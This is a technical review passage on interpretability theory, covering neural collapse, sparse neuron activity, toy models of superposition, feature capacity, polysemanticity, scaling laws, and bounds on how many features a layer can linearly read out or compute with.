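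Classifiers can show an extreme form of low rank called neural collapse. *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training* (Papyan, Han and Donoho, 2020) describes how this happens when training continues after the classifier makes no more errors on its training data. The last-layer activations of all examples in a class converge to the class average, and the averages spread out at equal angles. The rows of the last weight matrix line up with these averages, so the network in effect picks the nearest one. With ten classes, the averages differ along only nine dimensions, however wide the layer is. A probe could read a photograph's class from such a layer, but not anything else about the photograph, such as its background colour.

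Language models are unlikely to collapse in this way. Many contexts have several plausible next tokens, so the training error never reaches zero, and the vocabulary is usually much larger than the number of dimensions. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (2023) notes that the equal-angle arrangement is generally impossible with more than d + 1 classes in d dimensions, and generalises it to directions that are as well separated as the space allows. Even in image classifiers, collapse on the training data may not carry over to new data, and *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) describes settings in which more collapse is associated with worse test performance.

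### Most neurons are silent

Activity can become sparse without a training penalty that encourages it. Li, You and colleagues (*The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, 2022) measured activity in the MLP layers of T5, a Google language model with ReLU neurons. At the start of training, about half the neurons in a layer were active on any one token, as expected from random weights. After training, an average of about 3% were active in T5-Base, or roughly 90 of the 3,072 neurons in each layer.

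In the first layer, about 93.5% of the neurons were active less than 10% of the time, but none was permanently silent, so the low activity wasn't because most neurons had stopped working. Wider networks had more active neurons, but these made up a smaller percentage of the total.

Sparse activity might simply reflect the structure of the data, so Li and colleagues removed that structure in experiments with an image transformer:

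- They replaced all labels with random ones. Fewer than 10% of the neurons were active in every layer.
- They replaced the images with random pixels. The share again stayed below 10% in every layer.
- They supplied an endless stream of random images with random labels, so that the network could not fit the data. The share rose to between 10% and 20% in some middle layers, still far below the initial 50%.

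Neuron activity became sparse even when the data had no structure to learn, although the data affected how sparse each layer became. Sparse activity is therefore poor evidence that the data consist of sparse features.

Li and colleagues trace the effect to the start of training. Suppose the last layer computes the sum of aⱼvⱼ over all neurons j, where aⱼ is a neuron's activation and vⱼ its output vector, and the target is y. For a loss of half the squared error, the slope with respect to one activation aᵢ is

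vᵢ·(Σ aⱼvⱼ − y).

At the start of training, the output vectors are random with mean zero, independent of the target and uncorrelated with one another. All the terms therefore average to zero except aᵢ times the squared length of vᵢ, which is positive for an active neuron. Gradient descent tends to reduce active neurons' activations because their random contributions only add to the error. The theorem also covers cross-entropy loss, but it applies only to the last layer and to the start of training. Once training is under way, the output vectors depend on the targets and the other terms no longer average to zero.

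### Why activity stays low

*Bug or Feature²* (Shvetsov, Serkov et al., 2026) extends the argument to every layer of a ReLU network, again only for the start of training. It also describes how the effect reinforces itself. A ReLU neuron never outputs a negative number, so making the next layer's weights more negative can lower the values of its neurons. More of those values then fall below zero, and ReLU sets them to zero. The weights drifted in the same way in a network trained on random numbers, except in the first layer, whose inputs had not passed through a ReLU.

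Normalisation can prevent this drift. In an image network whose normalisation subtracts the average, about 44% of the values entering ReLU were negative, compared with 89% in a small language model. Most language models with public weights released since 2023 use RMSNorm, which rescales the activations without subtracting the average. According to Shvetsov and colleagues, RMSNorm doesn't counteract the drift.

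A different explanation connects sparse activity with flat regions of the loss, where small changes to the weights have little effect. Peng, Qi and Shi introduced it in *A Theoretical Explanation of Activation Sparsity through Flat Minima and Adversarial Robustness* (2023). The later version, by Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Connection between Activation Sparsity and Flat Minima*, starts from the gradient for the first matrix of an MLP layer. A silent ReLU neuron contributes nothing to this gradient, so for one input to the layer,

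squared gradient = squared length of the input × number of active neurons × average squared gradient at an active neuron.

With cross-entropy loss, the squared gradient averaged over the training data equals a sum of curvature terms, which is small where the loss is flat. The average number of active neurons is therefore this sum divided by a product of input size and neuron gradients.

This equation holds for any weights, including random ones, so by itself it doesn't explain why activity becomes sparse. For that, the ratio has to fall during training. Peng and colleagues measured this fall in image transformers but didn't prove that it must happen. The curvature term rose in their measurements, and the ratio fell only because the denominator rose faster, so movement toward flatter regions can't be the whole explanation.

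The same equation suggests that training favours neurons that don't respond to small changes in their input, whether or not their output is zero. To separate unresponsiveness from zero output, Peng and colleagues replaced the usual activation function with functions that are flat at a value other than zero. In most of the deeper MLP layers, at least 70% of the neurons ended up on the flat part. These experiments also used a modification designed to strengthen the effect.

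### What remains in current models

Most current language models don't use ReLU. Their MLP layers usually have gated units, most commonly SwiGLU, according to *Prox* (2026). A SwiGLU neuron multiplies one linear function of the input by the SiLU of another. SiLU is a smooth relative of ReLU that turns most negative values into small negative numbers instead of zeros, so practically every neuron is always active if any nonzero value counts as active.

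The drift toward negative values still occurs with GELU, another smooth function. Shvetsov and colleagues took an image model trained with GELU, in which fewer than 2% of the outputs were zero, switched it to ReLU, and trained it for one more pass through the data. About 74% of the outputs were then zero, while accuracy fell only from 70.3% to 70.15%. The share of negative inputs to the activation function hardly changed, so most of these neurons had already output values near zero under GELU.

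In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) measured the largest share of an activation vector's entries that they could set to zero, smallest first, while keeping 99% of the model's performance. In LLaDA-8B, a language model that generates text by gradually filling in masked words, this share averaged 57% or 68%, depending on which vectors they trimmed. It tended to be larger in larger models of the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, but it varied considerably between tasks.

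The vectors that enter the MLP layers hadn't just passed through an activation function, but they tolerated about as much cutting as the gates did. Many of a vector's entries can be unnecessary even if nothing pushes them toward zero. Such a test therefore doesn't measure how many features are active. Removing half the entries might leave a feature spread evenly over 1,000 of them usable, and it might erase a feature stored in one small entry without affecting the benchmark.

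### From neurons to features

The output of an MLP layer is a sum of its neurons' output vectors, each multiplied by the neuron's activation. In T5-Base, this sum draws on 3,072 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 90 active at a time. It therefore fits the formula for linear, sparse and superposed features, with neurons as the features. But a neuron's activation need not correspond to any meaningful property of the text, and the experiments with random data produced the same kind of sum.

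Researchers more often study the residual stream, but by the end of T5-Base's 12 encoder layers, roughly 1,000 active neurons and the attention heads have written to its 768 dimensions. Even if we knew which neurons were active, there would be more unknown activations than equations. If the residual stream has a sparse decomposition, its features must be something other than individual neurons.

Sparse neurons don't guarantee sparse features, even within one layer. Suppose a layer has 1,000 neurons that each respond to a different temperature, so that exactly one is active on any input. A linear probe can read the temperature by giving the neurons weights from 1 to 1,000 in order of temperature, and this feature is never zero. Features can also be sparse when neurons are not. If a layer represented each feature along a direction that involves all 1,000 neurons, a single active feature would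 make every neuron active.

Sparsity thus depends on which directions we measure it along. ReLU acts on each neuron separately, which makes the neurons' axes special and lets training push activity along them to zero. The residual stream has no activation function of its own, so the arguments about silent neurons don't apply to directions in it. Those arguments show a bias toward a small k only if the features are neurons.

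### Fewer dimensions and more features

The low-rank bias can coexist with superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The bias leaves some dimensions unused, but rank limits only the number of dimensions that the activations span, and many overlapping feature directions can fit in the same few dimensions.

Súkeník and colleagues prove that low rank and overlapping directions can occur together. They treat the activations entering the last few layers as free variables and apply weight decay to these and to all the weights. With ten classes, each class then corresponds to a different pair of numbers from 1 to 5. Up to scale, the vector in the middle layers is (1, 1, 0, 0, 0) for the class for 1 and 2, and (1, 0, 1, 0, 0) for the class for 1 and 3. The vectors of two classes that share a number have a cosine similarity of 0.5, and all other pairs of vectors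 are perpendicular. A linear classifier can still recognise every class. For example, the first two entries add up to 2 for the class for 1 and 2, and to at most 1 for every other class.

Another matrix followed by a ReLU turns these ten vectors into ten linearly independent ones, so the last matrix can give each class its own output. Without the ReLU, five dimensions could produce at most five linearly independent outputs. By the same method, 45 dimensions are enough for 990 classes.

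With ten or more classes and at least three layers in the model, this solution has a lower loss than neural collapse, which would use ten dimensions for ten classes. The theorem assumes a squared loss and at least as many dimensions as classes. The example isn't superposition in the strict sense, because the layer has at least as many dimensions as features, but the features overlap even though there is room for them not to.

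Gradient descent doesn't always find low-rank solutions. In experiments on small image datasets, strong weight decay, high learning rates and narrow layers led to low rank. Weak weight decay, low learning rates or wide layers led to higher rank, and often to neural collapse. In *The Persistence of Neural Collapse Despite Low-Rank Bias*, Garrod and Keating (2024) extend the low-rank result to cross-entropy loss. They argue that collapse remains common because it is more prevalent in the loss landscape than other solutions.

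The low-rank bias may cause features to overlap. *Superposition in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) reports that in some training runs, the activations ended up spanning fewer dimensions than there were classes, so the classes had to share directions even though part of the layer was unused. Overlap in a trained network therefore doesn't prove that the layer was too narrow.

Whether low rank and superposition can both hold depends largely on k, the number of features active at once. Suppose a layer has 4,096 dimensions but its activations span only 500. To keep inputs distinguishable, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg require any 2k feature directions to be linearly independent, so 2k can be at most 500. With 20 active features, 2k is only 40, and the layer might represent many more than 4,096 features in total. The condition can't hold with 400 active features, whatever the total, because 2k would be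 800.

Low rank can also mean that the network hasn't learned the weaker features, as when a deep linear network stops training early, after learning only the strong patterns. Measuring rank doesn't distinguish the two cases. Szatkowski and colleagues found that activations in larger language models have a lower effective rank relative to their width, but effective rank doesn't measure how many features share those dimensions.

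Sparse autoencoders don't settle the question either. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, activations with lower effective rank had more dead dictionary directions, which never become active. These dead directions may not mean that the activations hold fewer features. *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that activations with a large average offset can make directions dead before the autoencoder is trained. The same autoencoder design had almost no dead directions on GPT-2, but 72% were dead on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structure. To show that a low-rank layer also has superposition, researchers would need to list more than d features that they can recover from it to a stated accuracy. Shi and colleagues found no such list for any of the trained networks in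 their survey.

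## When does training store more features than a layer has dimensions?

Nobody has a complete list of the features in a language model, so it is hard to count how many a layer stores. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, avoided this problem by inventing the features. Their toy model receives n numbers, the features. Each is zero with some fixed probability and otherwise lies at random between 0 and 1. The model compresses them into d numbers, with d smaller than n, and tries to recover them:

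1. A linear map computes the activation h = f₁w₁ + f₂w₂ + … + fₙwₙ.
2. The readout of feature i is ReLU(wᵢ·h + bᵢ), where bᵢ is a learned offset.
3. The loss is the sum of the squared errors, each multiplied by an importance Iᵢ that the researchers choose.

Linearity and sparsity are built in, and training determines only the directions wᵢ and the offsets. The model has stored feature i if the length of wᵢ is close to 1, and has dropped it if wᵢ shrinks to zero.

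In one experiment, the model had 20 features and five dimensions, and each feature was 30% less important than the one before. Without a ReLU, training always stored the five most important features along perpendicular directions. With the ReLU, it did the same when features were always active. As features became active less often, training stored more than five along overlapping directions, starting with the less important ones.

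The ReLU matters because it can remove interference from the readouts of absent features. With a linear readout, an active feature disturbs the readout of every feature it overlaps with, including absent ones. If all features become ten times rarer, the gain from storing an extra feature and the damage from interference both fall about tenfold, so overlap is no more worthwhile than before. But a ReLU sets negative readouts of absent features to zero. If all the interference is negative, errors occur only when overlapping features are active together, which becomes a hundred times rarer when each feature becomes ten times rarer.

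### Two features in one dimension

In the smallest case, the earlier example h = f₁ − f₂, two yes-or-no features share one dimension. Each feature is active with probability p, independently of the other. Their directions are +1 and −1, and without offsets the readouts are ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h).

| f₁, f₂ | Probability | h | Readouts | Total squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − p)² | 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
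| 1, 0 | p(1 − p) | 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | p(1 − p) | −1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| 1, 1 | p² | 0 | 0, 0 | 2 |

The model makes mistakes only when both features are active, so its average error is 2p². Shi and colleagues compare it with a model that uses the whole dimension for feature 1 and always predicts that feature 2 is absent, which has an average error of p. Sharing the dimension gives a lower error when p is below 1/2. At p = 0.01, the error is 0.0002 instead of 0.01. Making the features rarer doesn't help a linear decoder, which always leaves at least half of the variance of each feature unexplained.

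### The phase diagram

Now let feature 1 have importance 1 and feature 2 importance I. Dropping feature 2 costs Ip, dropping feature 1 costs p, and sharing the dimension costs (1 + I)p². Sharing therefore has the lowest loss of the three if

p < min(1, I)/(1 + I).

When the two features are equally important, the limit is again 1/2, but when one is ten times as important as the other, it falls to 1/11. The best solution changes abruptly at each boundary because the losses of two different solutions cross there.

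Elhage and colleagues mapped these regions by training ten models for each combination of sparsity and importance. Their phase diagram has the same three regions, in which the second feature is dropped, shares the dimension or has it to itself. The exact boundaries differ from those for yes-or-no features because their features take values between 0 and 1.

Comparing a few plausible solutions can miss a better one. In a comment published with *Toy Models of Superposition*, Tom McGrath calculated the exact expected loss of the two-feature model without offsets. In some settings, the best solution gives both features nearly the same direction, with weights close to 1/√2. McGrath uses this to explain a blurry area in the phase diagram where the three regions meet.

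The yes-or-no version shows why giving both features the same direction can help. With both weights at 1/√2, the model reads each feature as (f₁ + f₂)/2. This is correct when both or neither are active and off by 1/2 for each feature when only one is, so the average error is p(1 − p). That is always less than the error from dropping a feature, and it is less than the error from opposite directions, 2p², when p exceeds 1/3. This isn't superposition, because the two directions are identical and no decoder can tell which feature is active. If the model can use offsets, opposite directions are again the best of these solutions for every p below 1/2.

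### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With more features and dimensions, training can arrange the directions in many ways. To describe them, Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as

Cᵢ = |wᵢ|⁴ / Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², with the sum running over all features j, including i.

Elhage and colleagues call capacity "dimensionality". It is 1 for a feature whose direction is perpendicular to all others, and smaller otherwise. The features' capacities sum to at most d. For three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to each other, the inner products are −1/2, so each feature has a capacity of 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3.

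Elhage and colleagues trained models with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions at many levels of sparsity. The features' capacities clustered at a few fractions, each corresponding to a regular arrangement of features.

| Arrangement | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
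| Square antiprism | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Pairs of features pointing in opposite directions were the most common solution over a wide range of sparsity. Different groups of features lay in perpendicular subspaces, so a feature interfered only with the few others in its own group.

The ReLU also explains why a pentagon can work. For each feature, two of the other four directions are 144 degrees away and cause only negative interference, which the ReLU removes when a single feature is active. The two neighbours are 72 degrees away and cause positive interference of about 0.31. A negative offset can remove this too, but it also lowers the readout of active features, so training makes the directions slightly longer to compensate.

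Elhage and colleagues suspect that these shapes are partly peculiar to their model. Its features were independent and identical, and correlations between features change the arrangement. When they made one of five features in a plane rarer than the others, the pentagon first deformed and then collapsed into two opposite pairs, without the rare feature. The geometry also depends on the objective. In the model Scherlis and colleagues analyse, all features that share dimensions belong to one large group, so each neuron would respond to many of them.

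### When is half a dimension worth having?

Scherlis and colleagues treat capacity as a limited resource that features share. If the first half of a dimension reduces a feature's loss more than the second half does, two equally important features sharing one dimension should get half each. If the second half reduces the loss more, one feature should get the whole dimension and the other none.

They work this out for a network that has to compute a single number, Σ vᵢfᵢ², where vᵢ is the importance of feature i. The network squares each of its d neurons and adds up the results, which gives

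|h|² = Σ fᵢ²|wᵢ|² + Σ fᵢfⱼ(wᵢ·wⱼ), with the second sum running over i ≠ j.

The first sum matches the target if |wᵢ|² = vᵢ, and the second is interference. Assume that the features are independent, with mean 0, variance 1 and the same kurtosis κ. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a mean-zero variable divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a normal distribution and higher for variables that are usually near zero but occasionally large. With the best constant offset, the expected loss is

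(κ − 1) Σ (|wᵢ|² − vᵢ)² + 2 Σ (wᵢ·wⱼ)², again with i ≠ j in the second sum.

The factor κ − 1 is the variance of fᵢ². High kurtosis makes a dropped feature expensive but has no effect on the cost of interference. If we express the second sum through the capacities and choose the best length for each direction, a feature with capacity C contributes

(κ − 1)vᵢ² · 2(1 − C)/(2 + (κ − 3)C).

A dropped feature adds (κ − 1)vᵢ² to the loss, a feature with its own dimension adds nothing, and a feature with half a dimension adds 2/(κ + 1) of what it would add if dropped. When two equally important features share one dimension, they therefore add 4/(κ + 1) times as much loss as dropping one and giving the other the whole dimension. Sharing is better only if κ is greater than 3. Scherlis and colleagues prove that this threshold is the same for any number of features and dimensions. When κ is 3 or less,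 there is always an optimal solution in which each feature gets either a full dimension or none.

Sparsity helps in this model because it raises kurtosis. Suppose a feature is active with probability p, is +1 or −1 with equal chances when active, and is 0 otherwise. Its mean is 0, and its average square and average fourth power are both p, so its kurtosis is p/p² = 1/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 1/3. Rescaling the feature to variance 1 doesn't change this. If an active feature is instead uniform between −1 and 1, its kurtosis is 1.8/p, which exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. A feature's kurtosis can also exceed 3 without the feature ever being zero. For example, a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and long tails, has a kurtosis of 6.

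Above the threshold, importance determines which features share dimensions. Features above some level of importance get a full dimension each, those below 2/(κ − 1) of that level get none, and those in between get a fraction of one. With p = 0.1 in the first example, κ is 10, and features can share dimensions if their importance differs by less than a factor of 4.5. With p = 0.01, the factor is about 50.

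The number 3 is specific to this objective. Scherlis and colleagues also trained versions with ReLU and GELU and found the same general pattern, in which dense features switched abruptly between getting a full dimension and getting none, while sparse features shared dimensions. Sharing extended further in the ReLU model of Elhage and colleagues. With six features in three dimensions, even a feature orders of magnitude more important than the rest could end up in superposition.

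### The best solution and the trained one

Gradient descent may not find a solution even if that solution has a low loss. Elhage and colleagues had so much trouble training models with a two-dimensional layer that they trained each one several times and kept the run with the lowest loss. For a version with a second ReLU, on the compressed layer, they trained 1,000 models for each setting and showed only the best. Many of their figures therefore show models closer to the optimum than a typical run would produce.

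Training also moved in sudden steps in a model whose features all ended up in opposite pairs. Some features' capacities jumped between values and swapped with each other during training, and the loss dropped suddenly at the same moments.

Weight decay can affect whether superposition appears. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, trained a similar model with 1,000 features and between 10 and 100 dimensions, and varied the weight decay. With strong weight decay, the model stored about as many features as it had dimensions. With negative weight decay, which pushes every direction toward length 1, it stored nearly all 1,000. The data were equally sparse in both cases, so sparsity alone doesn't determine how many features a trained layer stores.

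In the toy model, weight decay shrinks the vectors of rare features to zero, because they reduce the error by less than their length adds to the penalty. In the deep classifiers that Súkeník and colleagues analysed, weight decay instead made features share directions, even though the layer had enough dimensions to give each feature its own.

### Neurons that mix features by accident

A neuron that responds to several unrelated features is called polysemantic. *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (Lecomte, Thaman and colleagues, 2024) shows that such neurons can arise by chance even in a layer with enough neurons for every feature, although researchers often treat them as a sign of superposition.

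Their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains this with an autoencoder like the one above, but with at least as many neurons as features, no offsets, and a penalty on the absolute values of the activations. Only one feature is active at a time. Each feature starts with small random weights to all neurons. Training increases each weight in proportion to its size, while the penalty reduces all weights by the same amount. Large weights therefore grow and small ones shrink to zero, until each feature has a weight to only one neuron, usually the one to which its weight was largest at the start.

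Two features have their largest initial weight on the same neuron with probability 1/d. If the two weights have the same sign, the features interfere, and training removes at least one of them from the neuron. If the signs are opposite, which happens half the time, the neuron stores one feature as a positive value and the other as a negative one, and the ReLU in the readout separates them perfectly. The loss is the same as with two separate neurons, so training does not move the features to different neurons.

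With n features and d neurons, there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs of features, and we should expect about n²/(4d) neurons to hold two features. For 256 features, that means 64 such neurons in a layer of 256, and still four in a layer of 4,096. Experiments with these sizes roughly confirmed the formula.

The cause of the mixing affects how one might remove it. If a layer lacks room, giving it as many neurons as there are features could be enough. Accidental mixing, however, would become rare only when the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. The researchers suggest splitting a mixed neuron into two slightly different copies and continuing to train, but they did not test this.

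The result depends on the assumption that features never occur together. If both features of a mixed neuron were active, they would cancel, as in the two-feature example, and this would push training towards separating them. A reader of the preliminary report predicted that the effect would disappear if features occurred together often enough. The researchers replied that most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together, but agreed that this needed testing. Networks are also rarely trained with the penalty on activations, although Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the neurons can have a similar effect.

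### Wider models and lower loss

Over a wide range of sizes, the part of a language model's loss that depends on size falls as a power of the number of parameters. This regularity is called a scaling law, and superposition may be one reason for it.

Liu and colleagues studied how the loss of their toy model depends on its width d. They made the i-th most common feature active with probability proportional to 1/i^α. If the model stores only the d most common features, its loss is proportional to the total frequency of the rest. For α above 1, the loss falls as 1/d^(α−1), so the exponent depends on the data. With α = 1.2, doubling the width reduces the loss by only 13%.

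If the model stores all features, the loss comes from interference instead. In a layer of width d, the squared cosine between two random directions averages 1/d. The squared error is proportional to these squared cosines, so doubling the width halves the loss, largely regardless of how common each feature is. The trained toy models followed this rule unless α was large. Liu and colleagues summarise the measured exponent as the larger of 1 and 2(α − 1), a formula they fitted to their experiments but did not derive.

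They then turned to four families of language models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia, with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its unembedding as the feature's direction. The average squared overlap between unembeddings was roughly proportional to 1/d. They fitted the models' losses with the formula

loss = A/d^a + constant,

where the constant absorbs everything that doesn't depend on size, such as the unpredictability of text. The fitted exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. For Chinchilla, a family of models from DeepMind, they inferred 0.88 ± 0.06 from published results.

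The fit is evidence against the simplest alternative, in which a model with d dimensions stores only the d most common tokens. Token frequencies roughly follow a power law with α close to 1. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, going from 1,000 to 2,000 dimensions would then reduce the size-dependent part of the loss by about 18%. The fitted exponent of 0.91 corresponds to a 47% reduction.

However, the fit doesn't show that interference causes the loss, because wider language models usually have more layers too. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the loss from limited depth may fall at a similar rate, but they don't know how it behaves. They also cite a model in which loss is proportional to 1/width without superposition, because many parts of the network do the same job and their random errors average out. That model applies mainly to networks with more parameters than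 they need, but it shows that different mechanisms can produce the same exponent.

The measured overlaps are weak evidence about what the model learned in training, because random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/d. Unembeddings must overlap in any model with more tokens than dimensions. The analysis also doesn't cover features in the middle layers. The toy model doesn't explain why language models would store all their features, because it did so only with negative weight decay, which language models don't use. Liu and colleagues suggest that the softmax loss may have the same effect, since giving rare tokens nonzero vectors lets the model lower their scores.

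### Faster training through a fixed bottleneck

Loss also falls as a power of training time. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) study how superposition changes the exponent of this power law. They train a network to multiply each of 1,024 features by a fixed factor. The i-th feature is active with probability proportional to 1/i^a, and its factor is 1/i^b.

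With a dimension for every feature, the network learns common features first and rare ones much later. Chen and colleagues derive that the loss then falls as t^(−α), where t is the training time and

α = (a + 2b − 1)/a.

For a = 1.1 and b = 0, the exponent is about 0.09, so doubling the training time reduces the loss by only 6%. When the features had to pass through a narrower layer, the exponent in the middle phase of training was close to 1 for all tested values of a and b. The network learned common and rare features at the same time. Later the loss levelled off, because the narrow layer limited how accurate the network could become.

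Chen and colleagues measured the exponent of 1 but did not derive it, and their evidence comes only from the toy model. Besides being narrower, the narrow network has a ReLU and learned offsets that the full-width network lacks, and they report that the exponent of 1 appears only when both are present. Because the map into the narrow layer is random and fixed, the experiment tests how superposition affects the speed of training and can't show why training would produce superposition.

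### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Interference might also make networks more vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are inputs with a small change chosen to cause a large error. If many features overlap slightly with feature 1, an attacker can change each of them a little and shift the readout of feature 1 a lot. In the toy models of Elhage and colleagues, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed, and it closely tracked the number of features per dimension. Training on attacked inputs reduced superposition, but eliminating it required attacks as large as 80% of the input's length.

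If superposition causes this vulnerability in real networks, adversarial training should reduce superposition there too. Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, using image classifiers of several designs trained on handwritten digits, pictures of clothing and small photographs.

To estimate how many features a layer uses, they trained a sparse autoencoder on its activations and calculated each dictionary direction's share pᵢ of the total activity. The effective number of features is

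F = exp(−Σ pᵢ log pᵢ),

and F divided by the number of neurons is their measure of superposition. If 100 directions have equal shares, F is 100. In toy models with known features, the measure had a correlation of 0.94 with the true degree of superposition.

Adversarial training did not consistently reduce superposition. When the task was easy for the size of the network, the effective number of features could increase while the network became more robust. The number decreased when the task was hard or the network was small. Bereska and colleagues conclude that the results contradict the simple hypothesis that superposition causes vulnerability.

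The test is limited by its measure, F, which depends on the autoencoder and on how evenly activity is spread across directions. If one direction has half of the activity and 50 others share the rest equally, F is about 14, although 51 directions are in use. Adversarial training could therefore raise F by evening out the activity of existing features. F also does not measure the angles between directions, and attacks in the toy models exploited the overlap between directions.

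## How many features can a layer hold and compute with if they must be read linearly?

A layer with d dimensions has room for far more than d nearly perpendicular directions. To see how many, suppose we choose every entry of n directions by a coin flip, as +1/√d or −1/√d. The inner product of two directions is then an average of d random signs. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages,

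P(|wᵢ·wⱼ| > μ) ≤ 2 exp(−dμ²/2).

There are fewer than n²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair exceeds μ is below n² exp(−dμ²/2). If n is less than exp(dμ²/4), this bound is below 1, so some set of n directions has no pair that exceeds μ. For d = 4,096 and μ = 0.1, that allows about 28,000 directions. Doubling d squares the number, to about 780 million.

This doesn't guarantee that a probe can read individual features from a sum of these directions. Suppose ten features are active, and each of their directions has an inner product of 0.1 with the direction of an absent feature. The ten contributions add up to 1, so a probe along the absent feature's direction reads it as fully present.

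### The price of a linear readout

Garg and colleagues ask how many dimensions are enough for one fixed set of linear probes to read all n features. They require every probe to be within ε of its feature's true value on every input with at most k active features, each with a value between −1 and 1. The feature directions and the probes can be any vectors.

The packing argument gives an upper bound. If all pairs of directions have inner products below ε/k, the interference from k active features stays below ε. Setting μ = ε/k shows that d of order k² log n/ε² is enough. For fixed ε, Garg and colleagues also prove a lower bound of order (k²/log k) · log(n/k), which holds for any choice of directions and probes:

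1. Put the inner products bᵢ·wⱼ of all probes and directions into an n-by-n matrix. Its rank is at most d, and its diagonal entries are close to 1 because each probe has to read its own feature.
2. If all other entries were zero, the rank would be n. A theorem by Noga Alon shows that the rank must still be large if the other entries are merely small. If d is too small, every set of about n/(4k) features therefore contains a pair with interference above ε/k.
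3. By Turán's theorem, a result about graphs, there must then be so many of these pairs that some probe gets interference above ε/k from at least 2k features.
4. At least k of these contributions have the same sign. When exactly those k features are fully active, the probe's error exceeds ε.

The proof requires ε > √5·k^1.5/√n. For a million features, ε must be above 0.07 when k = 10, and the bound covers k up to 12 when ε = 0.1. Garg and colleagues consider this a mild restriction because they are mainly interested in k of order log n or less. Shi and colleagues state the bound only for that range and for ε below 1/2.

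A nonlinear decoder can recover features from far fewer dimensions. Compressed sensing, a field of signal processing, does this with sparse optimisation, which finds the list of coefficients with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that reproduce the activation. For suitable directions, such as random ones, d of order k log(n/k) is enough to recover every k-sparse input exactly. The decoder needs fewer dimensions because it finds all the active features together and accounts for their overlap, while a fixed probe has to work whichever other features are active.

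The table evaluates the formulas for n = 1,000,000, with natural logarithms and without constants or the dependence on ε.

| Active features k | Linear, sufficient: k² log n | Linear, necessary: (k²/log k) log(n/k) | Sparse optimisation, sufficient: k log(n/k) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 345 | 190 | 61 |
| 10 | 1,382 | 500 | 115 |
| 20 | 5,526 | 1,445 | 216 |

The constants matter in practice. For k = 10 and ε = 1/2, the packing argument guarantees a linear readout only above about 22,000 dimensions, rather than the 1,400 you would get by ignoring the constants.

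### Worst cases and typical cases

The factor k² comes from requiring accuracy on every possible input. If the interfering contributions have random signs, they partly cancel, and k contributions of size μ typically add up to about √k·μ instead of kμ. *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (2026) uses this cancellation to show that a width proportional to k is enough if the readout only has to succeed with high probability. Whether the quadratic width requirement matters for a language model therefore depends on how often text activates features whose interference adds up instead of cancelling.

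The criterion also affects how much a ReLU helps. Garg and colleagues prove that following each probe with an offset and a ReLU doesn't improve the order of their lower bound for yes-or-no features, provided k is below √n. But in the toy models, the ReLU made sharing dimensions worthwhile. The results are compatible because the toy models minimise average error, which rare failures hardly affect, while Garg and colleagues require a guarantee for every input, which a single failure violates.

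Feature directions can also overlap strongly without any interference. For example, the directions w₁ = (1, 0) and w₂ = (1, 1) are only 45 degrees apart, but the probes b₁ = (1, −1) and b₂ = (0, 1) each have an inner product of 1 with their own direction and 0 with the other. Garg and colleagues construct large sets of feature directions that are all nearly parallel, and linear probes can still read every feature. Their construction needs long vectors and is impossible when all directions and probes have lengths close to 1. A high cosine between two concept directions is therefore weak evidence that probes will confuse the concepts.

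### All the ANDs at once

Garg and colleagues point out that a layer with d₂ neurons can take only d₂ linear readings of the previous layer, however many features the previous layer stores. To use many more than d₂ features, the layer has to compute with them while they share neurons, which researchers call computation in superposition.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) studies how to compute the AND of every pair of n yes-or-no features. One neuron can compute the AND of features f₁ and f₂ as ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1). At one neuron per pair, 1,000 features would need 499,500 neurons.

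Their construction instead connects each neuron to a random subset of the features, with weight 1 and an offset of −1. A neuron is active when at least two features in its subset are present. To read the AND of features 1 and 2, a linear readout averages all neurons that connect to both.

Suppose each connection exists with probability 0.01 and the layer has a million neurons. About 100 neurons then connect to both features. If feature 1 is present and feature 2 is absent, these neurons should output zero, and a neuron fails to do so only if it also connects to another active feature. With ten active features in total, this happens to about 9% of the 100 neurons, so their average output stays close to zero. This depends on sparsity, because with hundreds of active features most of these neurons would be active whether or not both features were present.

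For fixed k, the number of neurons needed grows only like log⁸ n/ε². This is far fewer than one neuron per pair of features when n is large enough, but not at realistic sizes. Shi and colleagues calculate that for a million features, log⁸ n is about 25 billion with base-2 logarithms. With ε = 0.1, the formula then gives about 2.5 trillion neurons, while there are only about 500 billion pairs.

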